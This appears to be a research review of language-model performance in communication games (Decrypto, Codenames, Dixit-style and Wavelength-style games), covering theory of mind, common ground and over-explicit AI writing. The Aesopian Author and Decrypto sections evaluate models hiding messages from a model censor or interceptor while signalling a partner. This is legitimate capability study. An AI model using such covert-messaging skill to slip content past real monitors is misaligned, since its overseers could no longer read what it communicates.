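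Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, tested fixed strategies in games with four civilians and two undercover players. They made Qwen2.5-72B always give specific descriptions, always give vague ones, or switch between the two at random. These were its win rates:

| Descriptions | As a civilian | As an undercover player |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | 69% | 36% |
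| Always specific | 66% | 20% |
| Always vague | 52% | 36% |
| Random mix | 61% | 27% |

Specific descriptions hurt undercover players, whose word didn't match the others', but hardly hurt civilians, who did much worse when they were vague. An undercover player can use the civilians' word to blend in but, unlike the chameleon in The Chameleon, can't win just by guessing it. Civilians therefore risk less by saying more to find each other.

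When Qwen chose its own strategy, it did about as well in each role as it did with the better fixed strategy for that role. GPT-5 did best when free to choose, and always being specific worked better for it than always being vague. The models may have adjusted to their role, but the prompt included basic strategic advice and sample descriptions, so they didn't have to work everything out themselves.

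Wei, Chen and Xu (2025) also built this trade-off into their prompts in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*. They had GLM4-9b, a small model, name its word's most prominent features in the first round, then limited the length of its descriptions in later rounds so that it wouldn't reveal too much.

A revealing description can still lose the civilians a game if an undercover player uses it to start describing their word. In one of He and colleagues' games, the civilians had "telescope" and two GPT-5-mini undercover players had "microscope". A civilian said you might find the object at an observatory. One undercover player then said it would take the object to an observatory "to study distant objects in the sky", and the undercover team won. GPT-5-mini was the only model in the tournament that switched to describing the civilians' word in this way. Undercover players who did so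 were voted out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

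## Can models hint to a partner while an opponent listens?

The players in The Chameleon have to hide a word without knowing whom to hide it from. In Decrypto, Alice knows that her hints should make sense to Bob but not to Eve. She and Bob also have the advantage of seeing the four keywords, which are hidden from Eve. Yet when Lupu and colleagues had language models play all three roles in 2025, Eve won the great majority of games.

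Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns, and lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right. Bob's mistakes count as miscommunications and Eve's successes as interceptions, so the score separates hints that were too obscure from hints that were too obvious. A hint may be one or two words long and must refer to a keyword's meaning, not its spelling or sound.

### How old hints give new ones away

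Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, numbered 1 to 4, and the first code is 2-3-4. Alice hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob matches these to jazz, thunder and plane and gets the code right. Eve might well connect "Zeus" with thunder, but she can't know that thunder is number 3, so she can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random.

Everyone then sees the correct code, so Eve learns that "bass" belongs to 2, "Zeus" to 3 and "takeoff" to 4. Suppose the next code is 4-1-3. The table compares plain hints, invented for illustration, with hints that Lupu and colleagues suggest for the same code.

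| Keyword | First turn | Plain hint, second turn | Subtle hint, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Star | – | "Sun" | "Clone" |
| 2. Jazz | "Bass" | – | – |
| 3. Thunder | "Zeus" | "Lightning" | "AC/DC" |
| 4. Plane | "Takeoff" | "Airport" | "Two" |

If Alice gives the plain hints, Eve can match "airport" to "takeoff" and "lightning" to "Zeus". "Sun" has nothing to do with "bass", so it must belong to 1. Eve then has the whole code without having to identify any of the keywords.

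The subtle hints reveal much less to Eve. "Two" refers to the two dimensions of a geometric plane. Programmers "clone" and "star" projects on the website GitHub, and if Bob doesn't know this, he might still think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. The easiest link for Eve to find is between "AC/DC" and "bass", which would lead her to the wrong number.

Each hint that Eve matches correctly shortens her list of possible codes. The first match cuts the list from 24 to six, a second cuts it to two, and a third leaves only the answer. A plain hint on the first turn does no harm at the time, but Eve can compare later hints with it. If the game lasts all eight turns, Alice needs about six hints for each keyword, and they should have as little in common as possible.

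### Why model teams lost

Lupu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 in full games: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were generally better as a team and as Eve, but they were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them.

In the published examples, models choose new words on the same theme. By the sixth turn of one game, the smaller Llama had already used "steed", "charger" and "mount" as clues for horse, and "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" for house. It then gave "beast" and "shelter", even though one more interception would end the game.

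In another game, the larger Llama first drafted "bee", "nation" and "toolkit" as hints for honey, population and equipment. It then replaced them with "nectar", "community" and "hardware" to make the hints "a bit more subtle". The new words referred less directly to the keywords, but Eve doesn't see them. She compares each hint with the earlier ones, which had been "city" for population and "machine" for equipment, and "hardware" is a fairly easy match for "machine".

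Surviving a turn didn't always mean the hints were good. In a game between copies of the small Llama, Alice repeated several old hints word for word. On the last turn, Eve matched all three hints to the right numbers but wrote the numbers down in the wrong order.

The instructions may have encouraged obvious hints. They included a sample of Alice's reasoning in which she hints "cap" for hat after an earlier hint of "top", and "flame" for fire after "heat", without considering what Eve will think. However, the researchers tried 625 combinations of prompt wordings with the two Llama models, and game length hardly changed. People who played the game read the same instructions.

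Two simple programs did better than any of the language models. They use GloVe and Word2Vec, older techniques that represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. As Alice, each program picks a hint at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword. If both players use the same lists, Bob never makes a mistake.

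The programs protect their hints from Eve by choosing at random among a fairly wide range of related words, without estimating what she will guess. A player could therefore beat these language models at Decrypto just by varying its hints more, without any theory of mind about the opponent.

Shared associations help a great deal when hints become more remote. For GloVe, the 50th closest word to "fire" is "oil", but for Word2Vec "oil" isn't among the closest thousand. A GloVe program and a Word2Vec program still played well together when they chose from 16 words, but lost most games through miscommunication when they chose from more than 128. Neither played well with language models.

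### Models also misread people's hints

Lupu and colleagues collected ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against the larger Llama 3.1. The people won four. They made the two kinds of mistake about equally often, with 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions.

The researchers then replayed these games with the same human hints but a different Bob or Eve. Two miscommunications end a game, so Bob could have at most 20 in total. The figures for language models are averages over three replays.

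| Player | As Bob: miscommunications | As Bob: games won | As Eve: interceptions | As Eve: games the people still won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 40% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 17% | 14.0 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 15.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 10.0 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 8.3 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0% | 6.3 | 47% |
| GloVe program | 20 | 0% | 9 | 20% |

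Most models were poor partners for a human Alice. Judging by the length of the games, GPT-4o got about one code in three wrong, compared with one in six for people. Claude, with its reasoning mode on, came close to people at about one in five. So these models not only gave hints that were too easy for an opponent, but also often failed to follow a partner's harder ones.

A sample game in the paper includes some hints that take an extra step to understand. The keywords were condition, task, issue and device, and the first hints were "problem" for issue, "pristine" for condition and "iPhone" for device. On the next turn, Alice used "GitHub" for issue, because programmers report "issues" there, "Xbox" for device and "shampoo" for condition. Bob guessed the code correctly. Eve placed "Xbox" and "shampoo" correctly but missed "GitHub".

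A model that did well with other models could still misunderstand people. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was the best language model in games without people, but with human hints it averaged 19.7 miscommunications and won no games. Pairing models with copies of themselves did not help either. In one game, a small Llama model hinted "biology" for "cell", and its copy took this to mean "mother", which was also a keyword.

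Ten games are too few for precise comparisons. Four wins out of ten are consistent with a true win rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, and replaying the same hints three times doesn't narrow that range. The paper also gives two different figures for how people did against the strongest interceptors, 33% in the text and 20% in the table. The replays probably exaggerate how badly models do as Bob, because a real Alice would notice that her partner was struggling and give easier hints. Even so, people won some games in a set-up where model teams rarely survived, so the rules alone don't explain the models' losses.

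### What will Eve guess?

When Lupu and colleagues asked the models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess, the larger Llama sometimes predicted that Eve would be wrong. All the other models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted on nearly every turn that she would get the code right. She actually did so about 52% of the time.

The mistake is easiest to see on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. In one example, the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and the code was 1-4-3. Claude's hints were "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". When it listed what Eve knew, it included the four keywords, although the rules are clear that she can't see them. It then matched each hint to its keyword and predicted that Eve would answer 1-4-3. Llama gave similar hints but predicted that Eve would probably guess at random.

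Young children often make a similar mistake in Jean Piaget's three-mountains task. Asked what a doll sees from the other side of a model of three mountains, they describe their own view. Claude likewise solved the puzzle with the information it had, and attributed the solution to someone who lacked that information.

The researchers added a reminder to the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords or even the set of possible ones, but this didn't solve the problem. In the published example, o1 acknowledged that she didn't know them, but still reasoned that she would think of hill, marriage and material and turn them into 1-4-3. Even if Eve had thought of those words, she couldn't have known their numbers.

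Accuracy is a misleading measure of these predictions. A model that always predicts an interception will be right about 52% of the time, because Eve intercepts that often. Llama's predictions were the least accurate, even though it was the only model that took Eve's ignorance into account. A model can correctly reason that Eve will guess at random, but any particular random code it predicts is unlikely to match hers.

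Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models often ignored the consequences of interception. But an obvious hint is a reasonable choice if Alice mistakenly believes that Eve can see the keywords. Alice would then expect Eve to follow any hint that Bob can follow, so she may as well make the hint as plain as possible for Bob.

### Remembering a wrong guess

Two further tests are based on an experiment with a box of Smarties. A child expects sweets, finds pencils, and then has to say what they thought was in the box before it was opened, or what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to either question.

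In the Decrypto version, Eve first guesses the four keywords. Then, in separate prompts, the researchers reveal the real keywords and ask either what she thought they were before the reveal or what a second interceptor would think they were. The first question tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own beliefs have changed. The second tests whether she can attribute a false belief to someone else. The researchers count only the turns on which her original guess was wrong.

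Most models did well on the weak version of the test, which only required the answer to differ from the real keywords. The strong version required the answer to match Eve's original guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time.

The strong version seems too demanding as a test of theory of mind. Each question was a separate prompt, so the model had no record of its original guess and had to come up with the same wrong answer again. A second interceptor might also reasonably guess something else. The weak version is closer to the question psychologists ask children, and most models passed it.

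Lupu and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2026. In their summary, they compared the models' weaknesses to those of children under five. The comparison fits the prediction test better than the Smarties tests.

They also report that newer reasoning models did worse on these tests than older models. The older model in that comparison is mainly the larger Llama 3.1, so this isn't much evidence of a general decline. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, goes further and describes reasoning models as worse at Decrypto itself. That is wrong for the games with human hints, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was the best partner, and it and DeepSeek-R1 were the two best interceptors.

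### Later results

No published Decrypto results seem to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent are in *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, for all three roles. It tried several ways of making a player think about the others, first with that player as Bob and then as Eve, with 1,000 games for each.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Games won as Bob | Games won as Eve |
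|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.4% | 87.4% |
| Told to consider its partner's view | 12.8% | 88.2% |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 13.6% | 93.0% |
| Trained with ToM2Vec | 14.8% | 93.5% |

ToM2Vec trains a model to predict its partner's reasoning as a short series of internal numbers instead of words. The training helped in both roles that interpret hints, but Bob's team still lost about 85% of games. In these comparisons the researchers improved only the interpreters, so the results don't show whether similar training would make Alice's hints subtler.

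Training on theory of mind doesn't always help models play the game. Lupu and colleagues also tested a version of the smaller Llama that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind stories. That version made fewer interceptions against people than the original model, and its games as Bob were shorter.

Other tests suggest that the 2025 results are out of date. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a large improvement on FANToM since 2023, although the newer models still did worse than people. In a 2026 study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, GPT-5 did better than a group of people at acting in ways that gave others particular beliefs. Neither test involves hints, so it is still unclear whether newer models would predict Eve's guesses better, or use those predictions when choosing what to say.

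### Codenames: one safe word or several risky ones?

In Codenames, a clue-giver doesn't need to hide anything from the other team. Each team's clue-giver knows which of the 25 words on the table belong to each team, which are neutral, and which one is the assassin. The clue-giver says one word and a number, such as "Hogwarts, 3", and their partner tries to pick that many of the team's words. The partner's turn ends at the first wrong word, and picking the assassin loses the game. The first team to find all its words wins.

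A clue for a single word can be as obvious as the rules allow, but finding words one at a time is slow. A clue for three words saves turns if it points to all three and to nothing else. Giving a good clue requires judging which words a partner will connect with it, and in what order.

Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, had each pair of models play 100 games. In the first version, a single team had to find nine words in as few turns as possible. Teams lost only by picking the assassin. The table shows pairs in which the same model played both roles.

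| Model | Words per clue | Games lost | Average turns when it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.3 | 8% | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 16% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 14% | 8.0 |
| o1-preview | 2.0 | 13% | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 22% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 25% | 6.7 |
| o3-mini | 3.4 | 19% | 6.1 |
| GloVe program | 1.7 | 0% | 5.2 |

Models that tried to cover more words with each clue generally lost more often, but needed fewer turns when they won. Because a loss counted as 25 turns, cautious models usually scored better. The exception was o1-preview, which won quickly but lost fewer games than the more cautious GPT-4o, so its clues must have been better as well as more ambitious. By contrast, o3-mini's clues were meant to cover 3.4 words on average, but its partner made only about two guesses per turn.

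With two teams, a slow team can lose to a faster one. The results suggest that too much caution loses games against an opponent, but not that the boldest player does best. Llama, the most cautious of the four models tested, won 48% of its games, while GPT-4o won 55% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was less cautious than GPT-4o, won 53.5%. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that taking more risks helps with two teams, because Claude went from the worst of the four models to the best. Claude had the highest win rate when it went first, at 57%, but not when both positions are counted.

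Many clues fitted one word well and the others hardly at all. GPT-4o gave the clue "Picnic, 2" when its team still needed plate, trunk and beach. Its partner picked plate, then wrongly picked jam. Llama gave "Spark, 2" when the assassin was bolt. All the models tended to concentrate on one word like this and overlook what else the clue might suggest. They seem to have chosen clues to fit the intended word without considering how a partner who could see the whole table would read them.

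Partners made a related mistake. After the clue "Wizard, 1", an o1 model correctly picked staff, then also picked hood, which belonged to the other team. Hood goes with "wizard", but a clue-giver who meant both words would have said "2". The two o1 models made an extra guess like this on about 15% of turns.

At their best, the models could also use allusions well. o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts, 3", which led its partner to pick school, spell and lion.

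As in Decrypto, the word-association programs excelled with a partner that used the same lists, but a GloVe program paired with a Word2Vec program lost more than a fifth of its games. In *Communicate to Play*, White, Pandey and Pan (2024) tried to reduce such misunderstandings by having the clue-giver infer its partner's cultural background from the partner's guesses, which raised the win rate among simulated players.

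In a later competition, AI agents had a more basic problem and often gave clues that broke the rules of Codenames. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a paper by the organisers and entrants of the contest, which was held at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, covers 944 agents that played Codenames and three other games. Illegal clues ended 85.4% of Codenames games in the first stage and 38.6% (339 of 879) in the final stage. The paper describes these clues as directly revealing hidden words.

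A clue like that is as obvious as a clue can be, but it probably reflects trouble with following rules more than a misjudgement of the listener, since nobody who understood the rules would choose a clue that immediately loses the game. The rate of illegal clues also varied widely between teams. The top-ranked small agent gave one in 4 of its 69 games. The runner-up gave one in 17 of 69, even though it had its model write code to filter out bad clues.

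The winner was a version of Qwen3-8B that its team had trained by trial and error on the contest's games. It also finished ahead of agents built on GPT-5, which had instructions but no special training. That ranking combined Codenames with two games that involve no clues. More than half of the Codenames games played by the top three small agents ended when a player gave an illegal clue. The result is good evidence that training can make a small model competitive in these games, but only weak evidence that the model gave better clues than GPT-5.

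## Can models aim a message at one reader and hide it from another?

Partners in Decrypto share four keywords. In Visual Allusions, Ahuja and colleagues gave two players much more to share, ten short stories that the other two players had not seen. The setup is like playing Dixit with a friend who has read the same obscure book. If you quote the book, your friend will probably find your card and the others probably won't, so you score.

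### Ten stories that only two players knew

Two copies of the same model had the stories in their prompts and played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also identified each copy's partner and explained the trick of referring to the stories so that only the partner would understand.

With shared stories, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. For example, if 80% of a model's clues had been obvious before, between 40% and 56% would be obvious now. As storytellers, these models scored about half of the maximum, so about half of their clues must have been just right. In the tournament without shared stories, they scored between 23% and 38% of the maximum, although they faced different opponents.

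Half is still a poor result for a player who can use a private reference. In the earlier worked example, a reference that only one guesser knew was just right 93% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one clue that worked. Its card showed a turkey, and its clue was "The family meeting was even more awkward than I remembered." One of the stories involves a Thanksgiving dinner, and the partner made the connection. The other players had little to go on because the clue mentions neither the turkey nor the meal.

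Claude Sonnet 4.5's clue "Fred says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish" was less successful. Fred presumably comes from one of the stories, but a guesser who has never heard of him can look for a jellyfish. Ahuja and colleagues found many clues like this, in which the models cited something from a story that only their partner knew, then gave the card away by adding a detail that anyone could see.

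### The Spark Coefficient

A storyteller's score shows that some guessers found the card and others missed it, but not whether the partner was among those who found it. Ahuja and colleagues measured this with what they call the Spark Coefficient. Let R(i→j) be the share of player *i*'s clues for which player *j* found the card. Then:

- Lift(i→j) = R(i→j) − the average of R(i→k) over the other guessers *k*
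- Spark(i, j) = [Lift(i→j) + Lift(j→i)] / 2

Suppose Ann and Ben are partners, Carl and Dee are their opponents, and each partner gives four clues.

| Storyteller | Partner found the card | Carl found it | Dee found it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 |

Their Spark Coefficient is the average of the two lifts, 0.375. It would be 1 if each partner always found the other's card and nobody else ever did, and −1 if the reverse were true.

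The coefficient is zero if every clue is obvious or every clue is obscure. It can also be zero when a storyteller scores on every turn, as long as the partner is no more likely than anyone else to find the card. Obvious clues add nothing to the coefficient, so a pair that gives them half the time cannot get above 0.5, which helps explain why the models' coefficients were fairly low.

Some models' high coefficients are unlikely to be due to chance, but the stories may not be the reason for them. The partner was a copy of the storyteller, so both may have associated the same things with a phrase. The partner may also have been a better guesser than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ahuja and colleagues calculated the coefficient only for games with shared stories, so we don't know what it would be for two copies without shared stories. The fall in obvious clues is better evidence that the stories helped, because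 it comes from comparing games with and without them.

### Sharing knowledge without knowing it

The models in those games were told that their partner had read the stories. In a second experiment, Ahuja and colleagues tested whether the models could find this out for themselves.

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one email to both of them, each would also know that the other knew. On one definition, two people mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that in turn.

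GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the first two had the stories. In some games they were told that they shared the stories, as in Betty's joint email. In the others, each was told only that it was a fan of the stories itself. All players remembered the last three rounds, so they could look for signs that someone else knew the stories, such as a clue that referred to one or a player who understood such a reference.

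| Model | Told that they shared the stories | Storytelling points per game | Clues that cited a story | Reasoning that showed awareness of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | No | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |

The figures are consistent with about ten games and 53 to 59 clues per row. If so, about a third of Gemini's clues were just right in both conditions, while GPT-5's success rate fell from 29% to 7%.

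Gemini kept citing the stories and scoring, although its reasoning rarely suggested that another player might know them. Ahuja and colleagues think that the stories simply influenced its clues. That would be enough, because GPT-5 had the same stories in its prompt and could follow the references. Similarly, Fred might forget that Barney may not know about Betty's visit and mention it without explanation. Barney would still understand if he happened to know about it.

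A speaker who knows that a partner has read a story can cite it for that partner and avoid it with everyone else. If Gemini was only drawing on its prompt, it would have cited the stories just as often in a game where nobody else had read them, and more of its clues would have been obscure. The experiment didn't include a game like that.

The prompt that didn't mention a partner described the stories as "relatively niche" and warned that the other players might not know them, so GPT-5's caution there was sensible. The other prompt recommended using references, so some of the difference between 93% and 20% may come from GPT-5 following the advice in each prompt.

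But the warning should have become less convincing as the game went on. Gemini cited a story in about five out of six clues, and GPT-5 had access to all of those stories. After a few rounds, GPT-5 had good evidence that Gemini could draw on them too. Yet GPT-5 hardly used the stories in its own clues, and only about one in ten of its reasoning traces reflected this evidence.

Ahuja and colleagues point out that a reasoning trace is imperfect evidence. They could see only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning. They had Gemini's full reasoning, but what a model writes before it answers may leave out things that affected the answer. The high figures in the other condition don't prove much either, because the prompt had just told the models that they shared the stories.

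GPT-5's behaviour and traces both suggest that it failed to notice, since a player who had noticed would probably have cited more stories. Gemini cited the stories almost as often whether or not it knew about its partner, so only its traces suggest that it failed to notice. The researchers counted story clues by asking models to name any stories that a clue referred to, and this request could itself have reminded them to use one.

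Ahuja and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a distinction in philosophy between having reasons for a belief and forming it. People may be entitled to draw a conclusion and still never draw it. Geurts, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, uses this distinction against some arguments that common ground involves infinitely many beliefs. Models might draw more of the conclusions they have reasons for if they had more time to reason, but the study did not test this.

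### Do newer models keep track of who knows what?

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models on a task that depends on the difference between private and mutual knowledge. Two copies of a model each play someone with a job, such as a tailor and a surgeon. They see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and have to choose the same one without communicating. The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

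| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can't know that "fabric" or "stitches" would suit the tailor |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested and newer than those in Ahuja and colleagues' games, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. Most of the other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second case, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what its partner didn't know. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of sixteen.

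The third case was much harder. Most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even then they succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled too without that instruction. Models usually failed by choosing a word that suited the player's own job.

"Bicycle" may not be such an obvious answer, though. The players had no information about how the list was made, and no people took the test, so it isn't clear how many people would have chosen it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage because it wrote the word lists.

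The second case suggests that a strong 2026 model can act on a difference in knowledge that it knows about. The prompt in this game stated who knew what, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to infer that from other players' clues and votes. The newer result therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would be better at inferring it.

### Attuned: closer than the other team

In Wavelength, a 2019 party game from CMYK, a player gives a clue to a point on a scale. If the scale runs from "simple" to "difficult" and the target is near the difficult end, "space travel" might be a good clue. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the game in *On the Same Wavelength?* to test whether models could give clues that any competent speaker would interpret correctly, a task for which an obvious clue is ideal.

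In Attuned, Ahuja and colleagues' version, two teams of two compete. Each team consists of two copies of one model and has its own ten stories. The sender sees a target between 0 and 100 and gives a clue, and both teams guess. The sender must get its teammate closer to the target than the other team, so it has a reason to give a clue that helps its teammate more.

The team with the closer guess gets 4 points if it is within 2.5 of the target, 3 if it is within 7.5, and 2 if it is within 12.5. If the closer guess is more than 12.5 away, it earns 1 point for the sender's opponents but nothing for the sender's team. The first team to reach 20 points wins.

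The *MindRead* score is the share of a model's clues that earned its own team 2, 3 or 4 points. Each model played 35 games.

| Model | MindRead | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 40% |

Ahuja and colleagues take these figures to show that models could communicate selectively about a third of the time. But clues that are equally clear to both teams would also produce figures like these, because two teams that guess equally well should each be closer in about half of the rounds that aren't tied.

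The published rules don't cover ties, but since only a closer guess counts, a tie is presumably a failure for the sender. Ties could be common, because the guesses are whole numbers and models may favour round ones. If the target is 30, for example, guesses of 25 and 35 are equally close. A guess that is closer than the opponents' but more than 12.5 points from the target also counts as a failure.

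If a fifth of rounds were tied and the teams were otherwise evenly matched, the sender's team would be closer in 40% of rounds. If its guess were within 12.5 points in five out of six of those rounds, the MindRead score would be 33%, even though the sender had done nothing to favour its teammate. The true shares aren't known, so the models may have been somewhat selective or not at all. We would need to know how often the opponents did better on the same clues to tell which.

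The win rates don't answer this question either, because a team can also win by guessing well from its opponents' clues. GPT-5-mini's 66% win rate comes from 23 wins in 35 games, which an average team could reach by luck.

Ahuja and colleagues looked at the mistakes and found that the models could usually connect a story to the scale but misjudged where their teammate would place the clue. One reason may be that the models in Attuned had no memory of earlier rounds. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that teams get better at Wavelength by looking at each result together and correcting their ideas about each other. If your friend puts "space travel" at 70 and you meant 90, you learn something for the next round.

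### Writing for a critic and a censor

A story gives an author more room to hide something than a one-line clue does. In The Aesopian Author, Ahuja and colleagues had models write up to ten stories set in an imaginary dictatorship. Each setting has a banned topic and a celebrated one. One setting is a steam-powered empire that bans writing about factory workers' suffering and celebrates its machines. The model tries to write each story so that a critic thinks it is about the banned topic and a state inquisitor thinks it is about the celebrated one.

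Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers. The inquisitor had the author's official profile and its own earlier verdicts. The critic had no information about the author but could consult all of the author's earlier stories. The author knew about this difference.

| Critic reads the story as | Inquisitor reads it as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Banned topic | Celebrated topic | Success |
| Celebrated topic | Celebrated topic | The author has conformed |
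| Banned topic | Banned topic | A strike |
| Celebrated topic | Banned topic | Contested, with no strike |

Three strikes end the game. These are the average results per game over 20 games for each author:

| Author | Successes | Conforming stories | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.20 | 5.15 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.20 | 5.70 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.90 |
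| Loyal author (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.40 | 8.35 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 did best, with 2.2 successes in ten attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly every game by the third strike, usually after about six stories, so it had fewer chances. It succeeded in about 14% of its stories, compared with 22% for GPT-5. As in the picture game, Ahuja and colleagues found that messages were often so explicit that the inquisitor noticed them easily.

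The loyal author in the last row was told to write only sincere propaganda, but still "succeeded" 0.4 times per game because the critic found a forbidden message that the author never intended. Some of the other authors' successes may also be due to an over-suspicious critic, or to two copies of the same model happening to give different verdicts.

The author's reputation made a large difference. The inquisitor's file sometimes described the author as loyal to the state and sometimes as a dissident or outsider.

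| Author | Successes with a loyal profile | Successes with a suspect profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 | 0.25 |

These averages imply that GPT-5 had a loyal profile in 12 of its 20 games, and that all 44 of its successes came in those games. A different mix of profiles would have changed its overall score. Even the sincere propagandist did worse with a suspect profile, with both readers accepting an average of only 6.5 of its ten stories as loyal, compared with 9.6 when its profile was loyal.

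Both readers also knew what banned topic to look for, which probably made the task harder. Models recognise the history behind an allegory far more often when a prompt tells them to look for it, so a reader without that prompt might have missed more of the hidden messages. The results therefore measure success against an alert censor and give little evidence of whether a casual reader would notice anything.

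### Do models also spell things out in ordinary fiction?

Most fiction doesn't have to get past a censor, so an author who states a theme plainly hasn't failed the way a Dixit storyteller does by giving an obvious clue. But if models also over-explain when nobody is competing with them, their obvious clues may come partly from a general writing habit.

*Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool, reviews earlier work in which writers criticised models for lacking nuance, subtext and symbolism, and for predictable endings with a moral. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) similarly describes model-written essays as instructive in tone, with little room for contemplation.

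In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. One AI passage imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. All three readers preferred the human version, and one complained that the AI passage "struggles not to spell out exactly what it means". The AI passage's last line explained what the reader had just read by comparing the events to a hero's journey with no villain and no fight.

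That study found, though, that readers preferred AI writing to expert human writing when the models had extra training on copyrighted books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly reports that models wrote at an expert level after extra training on high-quality books. So the complaint doesn't apply equally to everything a model can write. But readers can prefer a passage for many reasons, such as its rhythm or imagery, and a short excerpt may not show whether a whole story explains its theme.

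The largest comparison of whole stories is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which took 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt for each. Five models then wrote stories from the same prompts: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words.

The researchers then had one of these five models, Gemini 3 Flash, score every story, including its own, on 304 features. One was how explicitly the story states its themes or morals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another was whether the narrator comments on the themes from outside the characters' point of view. Both were among the 30 features that most reliably separated human stories from those of all five models. The models' stories stated their themes or morals more explicitly and were more likely to contain such comments.

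Human stories in *StoryScope* were more likely than model stories to name other works. Kommers and colleagues found a similar difference in Dixit, where people often alluded to films, songs and books and small models hardly ever did. The models in *StoryScope* are much larger and newer, so the shortage of references doesn't seem to be limited to small models or short clues.

The scores came from one of the models in the comparison, but people checked 240 of them and mostly agreed. A bigger problem is that the human stories had already been selected and edited for publication, while the models wrote theirs from a single prompt. An editor might well have cut a sentence that explained the moral. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing finished stories with first drafts.

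But light editing of the AI stories probably wouldn't have been enough. After the researchers had edited the style, a program that looked only at narrative choices, such as plot and the handling of themes, could still tell human stories from AI ones, scoring 94 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. To leave a theme unstated, a writer may have to change what happens in a story, or when the reader finds out about it, as well as the wording.

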